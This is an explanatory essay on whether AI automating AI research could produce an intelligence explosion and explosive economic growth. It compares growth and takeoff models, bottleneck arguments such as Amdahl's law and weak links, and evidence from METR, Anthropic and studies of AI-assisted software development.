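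The share of work done by AI is also an awkward measure of how much it speeds up research. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog points out that having AI changes what work a company does. Suppose Anthropic's engineers now ask Claude for hundreds of small analyses that nobody would have bothered with before. Claude's share of the work rises, but the next model may not arrive any sooner.

More code does not bring proportionally faster progress either. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude wrote code faster than people at Anthropic could review it, so review became the bottleneck. Amdahl's law applies here too, with review limiting the overall speedup as laboratory experiments do.

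The most direct measure is the pace of AI progress. A METR report from autumn 2026, based on Anthropic's internal data, found that progress sped up in late 2025 and that faster growth in training computation was not the cause (quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. According to Woodhouse's *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, Anthropic has acknowledged that its current pace could be twice that of 2024–2025.

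Anthropic's engineers merge about eight times as much code as before and feel four times as productive, while the company may be advancing about twice as fast. These figures cover different periods, but the gains shrink from code to productivity to overall progress, as they would if there were bottlenecks. Doubling the pace would be a large change, but it would not show that the feedback loop sustains itself, because Anthropic's computing power and staff were also growing.

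Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's report uses Anthropic's own capability index and data that are not public. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says public knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. METR's report still led several forecasters to expect superhuman AI sooner, according to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. Zvi agrees that they should expect it sooner but thinks most of the evidence was already in the companies' own statements.

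### Naam's case for a weak loop

In September 2026, the technologist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam used public figures to estimate, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, that the loop would have to become roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. Under the estimate based on Anthropic's staff survey, it would have to become less than twice as strong, while the estimate based on METR's survey of other workers comes close to Naam's range. Much of the disagreement could therefore be about how much faster AI has made researchers.

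Noahpinion, the blog that published Naam's essay, summarizes his reasons. OpenAI's data showed AI automating only short parts of the research process. He argued that each gain in capability should speed up research less than the last, and that further gains will take exponentially more computation and money. He also saw no sign yet that progress was speeding up.

METR's later report contradicts the last of these, at least for Anthropic. The growth models already include diminishing returns. The shortness of the tasks is also weaker evidence than it seems. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, notes that much of an AI researcher's work is jobs that take a few hours, such as cleaning data and launching experiments. AI that handles only such jobs could take over much of the work. But the human limit still applies, and with half the tasks automated, the pace can be at most about six times the original.

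The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress takes more resources than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This fits a β above zero, which both models assume.

### Lambert's "lossy self-improvement"

Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher who writes Interconnects, accepts that AI is improving AI but expects some of the gains to be lost. He argues that a runaway loop would require models to keep producing better successors without outside help, each improvement to be larger than the last, and friction not to build up. He instead expects "lossy self-improvement", in which AI becomes central to research but progress is closer to linear than exponential.

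His main reason is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can try thousands of changes to lower one test score, but a leading model has to be good at many things at once, and a change that helps with one often harms another. He says over 90 per cent of the difficulty in the last stage of training is gaining the final 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially without harming other abilities. Automated methods hardly changed his work during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, although many people at the time expected them to take over the design of neural networks.

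He also expects people to keep control of the largest decisions. Most of the improvements that AI currently makes use less than a million dollars of computing a day, and he doubts that companies will let AI systems spend billions on experiments by themselves. This prediction about what managers will do could be wrong if competitors gain by delegating more.

Dwarkesh Patel draws the opposite conclusion from AI's recent successes in mathematics. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, he says AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI excels at, where great persistence uncovers many easy gains that people have missed. The two disagree about how much of AI research has a clear measure of success. If most of it does, AI could improve at research as suddenly as it did at mathematics, but if the hard part is choosing the measure, more persistence will not help much.

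Direct evidence on this is limited and mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that in AI companies' own tests, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but solved few of the complex debugging problems. They also cite a 2026 study by Trehan and Chopra, which found AI weak at both choosing and carrying out research ideas. These results fit Lambert's view, although test problems differ from those that come up when a company trains a real model. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, by contrast, Claude Mythos Preview beat people 64 per cent of the time, which suggests that AI's judgement is improving too. However, Anthropic was testing its own model, and choosing well at one point in a project is easier than planning the whole project.

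Lambert's forecasts have a mixed record so far. In 2025, Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* predicted a lot of progress but no obvious acceleration. METR's finding about Anthropic is evidence against the second part of that prediction. His doubt that research would soon run 100 times as fast, as the *AI 2027* scenario supposed, still holds.

### Faster at research, but not at everything

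Cunningham and colleagues build a similar concern into their model by separating "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" capabilities, which are useful in the wider economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. AI could therefore get better and better at AI research, mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the results, while its ability to run a sales team or treat patients improves at the old pace.

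Broad capabilities may lag behind algorithmic efficiency if better algorithms stop raising them by as much as before. Suppose a doubling of efficiency now adds as much to an AI's skill in medicine as to its skill in programming. If medical data run short, the next doubling may add half as much in medicine, and the one after that a quarter. Efficiency could then double faster and faster without progress in medicine speeding up.

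Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, makes a stronger version of this case under the subtitle *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*. His reasoning runs:

1. Nobody gets good at most things without practice.
2. AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most things.
3. Learning more from each example does not help where the relevant data do not exist at all.
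4. Simulations and synthetic data do not help either, partly because automated researchers cannot judge success at a task they do not yet understand.
5. So automating AI research will not quickly produce an AI that is superhuman at everything.

The second and third steps are the most open to challenge. Forethought suggests that companies could pay workers to record what they do, so the missing data may be obtainable, though slow and expensive to collect. Cunningham and colleagues add that an AI working on narrow goals might discover algorithms that learn from very few examples while in use. Such a system could learn on the job, as a new employee does, without needing the data in advance. But it would still need time on the job, and where results take months to appear, it would have to wait for them.

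## From faster AI research to faster economic growth

Better AI raises economic growth only if people use it to produce more goods and services, or to invent better ones. Cunningham and colleagues model this as a separate step from AI research. In their model, this step depends on broad capabilities, meaning those useful outside AI development. The extra output then pays for more chips and data.

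Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth differ enormously. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites one estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, and another that it will add 0.7 points. A blog post, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), predicts that the economy will be growing by at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. At that rate an economy doubles in less than three years, compared with 35 years at 2 per cent.

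### An economy made of tasks

Much of this disagreement is about the model in Aghion, Jones and Jones's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In it, production consists of many tasks, all of which people can do and a growing share of which machines can do. The model combines the tasks into output with the same constant-elasticity formula that Whitfill and Wu used for labour and compute. With σ below 1, more of one task only partly makes up for less of another, just as a hospital with unlimited X-rays still needs nurses.

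When σ is 0.5 and all tasks are equally important, output is the harmonic mean of the task amounts, which is one divided by the average of their reciprocals.

Suppose an economy has ten tasks, each done by ten workers who together produce one unit of it. To calculate output, we divide one by the amount of each task, average the results, and divide one by that average. Output is therefore 1. If machines then make nine of the tasks unlimited, those nine results fall to zero, the average falls from 1 to 0.1, and output rises to 10. Nine-tenths of the tasks are now free, but output is only ten times as high, and better machines for those tasks cannot raise it further.

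This calculation leaves 90 workers idle. If they all move to the tenth task and are as good at it as the others, 100 workers produce ten units of it. The average falls to 0.01 and output rises to 100. Moving workers raises the limit because it puts the people freed by automation on the task that holds output back.

If h is the share of tasks left to people, the limit on output, as a multiple of the original level, is

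(1/h)^(σ/(1−σ)) if workers stay where they are, and (1/h)^(1/(1−σ)) if they move.

The second is the human limit that Tadepalli applies to AI research. The table gives both for three values of σ.

| Tasks that become unlimited | σ = 0.3: stay / move | σ = 0.5: stay / move | σ = 0.61: stay / move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 / 2.7 | 2 / 4 | 3 / 5.9 |
| 90% | 2.7 / 27 | 10 / 100 | 37 / 370 |
| 99% | 7.2 / 720 | 100 / 10,000 | 1,340 / 134,000 |

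Real economies would fall somewhere between the two figures. An accountant may need years to retrain as a nurse, and may never become a good one. Machines also do many tasks already, so automating those tasks further frees few workers.

The model explains why past automation did not make growth accelerate. In an older version with σ = 1, the long-run growth rate is g/(1 − α), where g is the growth rate of general technology and α is the automated share. If g is 1 per cent, growth is 1.5 per cent when α is a third, 2 per cent when it is a half and 10 per cent when it is nine-tenths. Under this version, growth should have risen with every wave of automation since the steam engine, but American growth was fairly steady for most of the twentieth century.

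With σ below 1, the sectors that improve fastest become a smaller part of the economy. As machines made food and manufactured goods cheap, people spent a smaller share of their income on them, and slow-improving services came to dominate. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Aghion and colleagues show that growth can then stay steady if machines take over the same fraction of the remaining tasks each year. At σ = 0.5, automating 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year produces growth of about 2 per cent. In their simulation, the share of tasks done by people shrinks toward zero, but people still earn about two-thirds of all income because their work is scarce. Another explanation for steady growth, which they credit to Acemoglu and Restrepo, is that people have invented new tasks as quickly as machines took over old ones.

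### The case for explosive growth

The limits in the table disappear when machines can do every task. At present, companies can use their profits to build more machines but not to create more workers, so eventually there are too few people to operate additional machines. An AI system that can do everything a worker does is itself a machine, and companies can build more of it. Labour then accumulates like capital, and an economy with twice as many machines produces twice as much.

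This alone would not make growth explode. Jones and Tonetti assume an economy that invests 20 per cent of its output, loses 5 per cent of its capital to wear each year and has capital worth two and a half years of output. Investment adds 8 per cent to the capital stock each year, so the economy would grow by 3 per cent a year if it were fully automated. But if better technology doubles what each machine produces, investment adds 16 per cent a year and growth rises to 11 per cent. After another doubling, growth reaches 27 per cent.

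More AI workers do more research and produce more ideas. Each new idea can improve every machine in the economy, which raises output and pays for more AI workers. Because the economy also keeps adding hardware, growth can keep accelerating even if the return to research is below 1, as long as useful ideas never run out.

Growth can also speed up before machines do everything. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, studied 151 computer vision models published between 2012 and 2021. They estimated that research with deep learning is about five times as capital-intensive as ordinary American research in science and engineering. In their growth model, the long-run growth rate of ideas is

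(k + l)/(β − k) × population growth

where k is the elasticity of progress with respect to research equipment, l is its elasticity with respect to researchers, and β again measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, k is 0.1 and l is 0.4, ideas grow 1.25 times as fast as the population. If research comes to depend mostly on equipment, so that k is 0.4 and l is 0.1, they grow five times as fast. As k approaches β, growth rises without limit.

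Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that widespread use of deep learning in research would make American productivity grow 1.7 to 2 times as fast as its 70-year average. The result depends heavily on β, which they set at 0.5 to illustrate the effect. With the values of k and l above, Bloom, Jones and colleagues' estimate for the American economy corresponds to a β of about 1.5. At that value, the same shift towards equipment would raise growth by only 27 per cent, rather than fourfold.

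### What could hold growth back

The main objection is that some essential tasks may stay slow. Jones and Tonetti give the examples of helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. If 5 per cent of tasks always need people and σ is 0.3, unlimited output of everything else makes the economy only 3.6 times as large if workers stay in their current tasks, or 72 times if they can move to the tasks that still need people. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Capable robots might take over some of them, so a few examples that look difficult today do not prove that 5 per cent will remain.

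Kelly's point about slow experiments also applies here, because drug trials, for example, would still take years even if AI did all the thinking. Regulation could also limit growth. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish research that AI could do from research it actually does, because rules or slow adoption may keep people in their jobs. But such rules would have to apply almost everywhere to hold back the world economy for long. If a country with a tenth of the rest of the world's output grew by 20 per cent a year while the rest grew by 2 per cent, it would overtake all the others combined after about 14 years.

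Explosive growth would also need huge investment. At today's ratio of capital to output, growing by 30 per cent a year would mean investing almost 90 per cent of everything the economy produces. Such growth is therefore possible only if new capital produces far more for its cost than today's buildings and machines. AI hardware might, since a $50,000 computer that replaced work worth $100,000 a year would pay for itself in six months. But as companies build more of these computers, the price of the work they do falls, and electricity or workers for the remaining human tasks become scarce instead.

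### Davidson's takeoff model and GATE

In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a model of AI development and economic growth. In the model, AI can do more tasks as the effective compute used to train it grows. Automation raises output, and part of that output pays for more chips and research, which lead to further automation.

Davidson measured takeoff from the point where AI could do 20 per cent of the economy's cognitive tasks to the point where it could do all of them. How long this takes depends mainly on how much more effective compute the second point requires. His central guess was about 10,000 times as much. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a 10,000-fold increase takes four years, a 100-fold increase takes two, and a 100-million-fold increase takes eight. His median estimate for takeoff was about three years, shorter than four because automation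 speeds up growth along the way. With his central settings, AI could do every cognitive task by 2040, and with his aggressive settings, by 2027. Davidson built the model before developers began training language models to reason at length.

Epoch AI's GATE, released in 2025, is an interactive model of the same kind. It adds investors who look ahead and decide how much to spend on AI, and it makes rapid increases in investment costly. Real investors will behave like those in the model only if they expect similar returns.

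Its fast growth depends partly on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Epoch AI sets this at about 0.61, the value Tadepalli borrowed, while Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. If nine-tenths of tasks can be done in unlimited amounts and workers can move freely to the rest, output can rise about 370-fold with an elasticity of 0.61 but only 27-fold with 0.3.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus looked in economic statistics for signs of an approaching growth explosion. In his model, whether growth accelerates depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily information (computers and software) can replace other inputs. If σ is above 1, cheap computing gradually takes over the economy and growth accelerates. If σ is below 1, computing becomes a smaller part of the economy as it improves.

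Nordhaus therefore checked whether productivity growth was accelerating, whether more income was going to the owners of capital, and whether computers and software were becoming a larger part of the capital stock. Most of his tests came out negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near.

More recent figures are mixed. Jones and Tonetti report that the share of American business income paid to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, as expected if σ is below 1. But the share of income going to all capital rose from 33 per cent in 2000 to 42 per cent in 2023. Both trends mostly concern computers that people had to operate, so they may reveal little about AI that replaces the operator. Tests of this kind can also detect an acceleration only after it has begun.

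### Weak links in past and future growth

Jones and Tonetti call tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". Their simplest calculation shows how little the economy can gain when AI perfects one part of it. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American output. If everything it does became unlimited, output would rise by about 2 per cent at σ = 0.5, and by less at σ = 0.3. If half of all human work, worth a third of output, became unlimited, output would rise by just under a fifth at σ = 0.3, but to 3.4 times its original level at σ = 0.75.

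These figures apply if the replaced workers stay idle. If they could all move to the remaining human work and do it equally well, the gain from automating half of human work at σ = 0.3 would be about a half instead of a fifth.

Over decades, the speed of automation also matters. To measure it, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in several industries and estimate how far machines had taken over each one since the mid-twentieth century. They call this measurement "heroic". On these estimates, American businesses would have lost at least 87 per cent of their productivity growth since 1950 if machines had never taken on new tasks. Automating a task brings little gain at first, because companies switch when the machine costs about the same as the worker, but the gain grows as the machine improves faster than people do.

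Their forecast depends mainly on how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. They estimate that this gap is at least 3.6 percentage points a year for private business as a whole and at least 9.5 for the computer industry, and they simulate the future with each value.

| | Machines improve as in all business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
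| Strength of feedback (above 1, growth explodes) | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Annual growth | 2.5% by 2075 | 4.2% at the start, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060 |

The strength of feedback combines the difficulty of finding ideas with the gains from automation and investment. The first case falls just short of an explosion. On Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula, changing only σ, from 0.3 to 0.5, would raise the strength of feedback to about 1.3. Even so, the acceleration would be slow at first. In the first case, whether machines can eventually do every task or 3 per cent always need people makes no visible difference for about 75 years. In the second case, the same 3 per cent is enough to prevent the explosion.

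The forecast is also sensitive to ChatGPT's estimates of the pace of automation. If automation has been only half as fast as estimated, the minimum advantage of machines across all business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones concludes that growth will not accelerate much until AI has removed the vast majority of weak links. He adds that weak links may make the dangers arrive sooner, because someone misusing AI needs to break only one link to do great damage.

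*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the gap between the two groups largely to these bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor also expects automation to come sooner than Jones and Tonetti do, and so expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in their fastest scenario. The past speed of automation is a poor guide to its future speed if AI can learn many tasks at once, because earlier machines mostly had to be designed for one task at a time. But even if office work were automated faster, the tasks that AI still could not do would limit growth.

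### Marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. He called this the "marginal returns to intelligence". The economist Benjamin Jones, who co-developed the task model, turned the question into a formula in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He treats a research project as a set of tasks and asks what share of them AI can do, how good it is at them, and how strongly the other tasks hold the project back.

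Machines, laboratory equipment and buildings account for about a third of research spending. If σ is 0.5 and the work they do became unlimited, research would go only 2.25 times as fast. If AI could make only half of that work unlimited, research would go 1.44 times as fast.

AI speeds up progress much more by taking over human tasks. If unlimited machines did a quarter of the tasks that researchers now do, in addition to everything machines already do, progress would be four times as fast. If they did nine-tenths, it would be 225 times as fast. At σ = 0.5, no level of intelligence makes a tenfold acceleration possible until AI can do about half of the human tasks.

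The 225-fold figure assumes that laboratory equipment also becomes unlimited. If AI takes over nine-tenths of the human work but the equipment stays as it is, the tasks left unchanged account for 40 per cent of today's spending, and research can go at most about six times as fast. In general, if those tasks account for a share q of spending, the limit is

(1/q)^(1/(1−σ))

This formula is for an economy in which workers can move between tasks. I use it here because a research director can likewise shift money to the tasks slowing the project. The shares in the table are invented, but their order follows Benjamin Jones's comparison of fields.

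| Field | Share of spending AI leaves unchanged | Limit at σ = 0.33 | Limit at σ = 0.5 | Limit at σ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 5% | 89 times | 400 times | 8,000 times |
| Software design | 15% | 17 times | 44 times | 296 times |
| Drug development | 60% | 2.2 times | 2.8 times | 4.6 times |
| Particle physics | 80% | 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 2 times |

σ makes a great difference in mathematics and very little in particle physics, where most of the work stays as slow as before whatever its value.

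Benjamin Jones gives two reasons for a σ near 0.5. First, an earlier study he co-wrote of hundreds of scientific and technical fields found roughly that value in the median field. But the study measured how the abilities of people in a team combine, and AI may combine with people differently. Second, he points out that a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced nearly as much. Someone still has to choose the question and find the data. This comparison is good evidence about machines that only calculate, but weaker evidence about AI that can also help choose the question.

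Finding a promising idea is often only the start of the work. In the San Francisco Fed's *AI in Research & Development* (2026), the transcript of a talk, Benjamin Jones describes GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that proposed about ten times as many stable materials as people had known before. Researchers still have to find out which are useful and how to make them.

The economy has a second set of bottlenecks. If AI makes mathematics and software advance a hundred times as fast while medicine and construction advance twice as fast, overall growth depends mostly on medicine and construction. Benjamin Jones therefore thinks smaller accelerations are more likely, but they would still matter. If living standards grow 1.8 per cent a year, they become about 15 times as high in 150 years, compared with nearly 50 times as high at 2.6 per cent.

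### From more code to more software

Software should be one of the fields where AI helps most, and it already provides data on the extent to which faster work leads to more finished products. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. The number of commits (saved changes to a program), which was the measure of coding activity, rose by 40 per cent with tools that complete lines of code, by 140 per cent once developers also had agents they could direct step by step, and by 180 per cent with agents that work independently.

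The gains shrank at each later stage. According to MIT Sloan, developers with AI started 50 per cent more projects and published 30 per cent more releases. Someone still has to decide what to build, check that it works and prepare it for users. Part of the difference may also come from how output was measured, since an agent can save its work more often without achieving more.

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, lower than the values in any of the growth forecasts above. A rough calculation with the constant-elasticity formula gives the study's 30 per cent rise in releases if coding made up about 57 per cent of the work before AI and became 2.8 times as productive. In the same calculation, unlimited code would raise releases by only 33 per cent. Developers could do better by also automating testing and review, or by reorganising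 their work around the new tools, which may take years.

The study also found moderately more new apps across four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use. New apps may need more time to find users, and many useful programs never appear in an app store. But faster programming also doesn't give people more hours to spend on apps.
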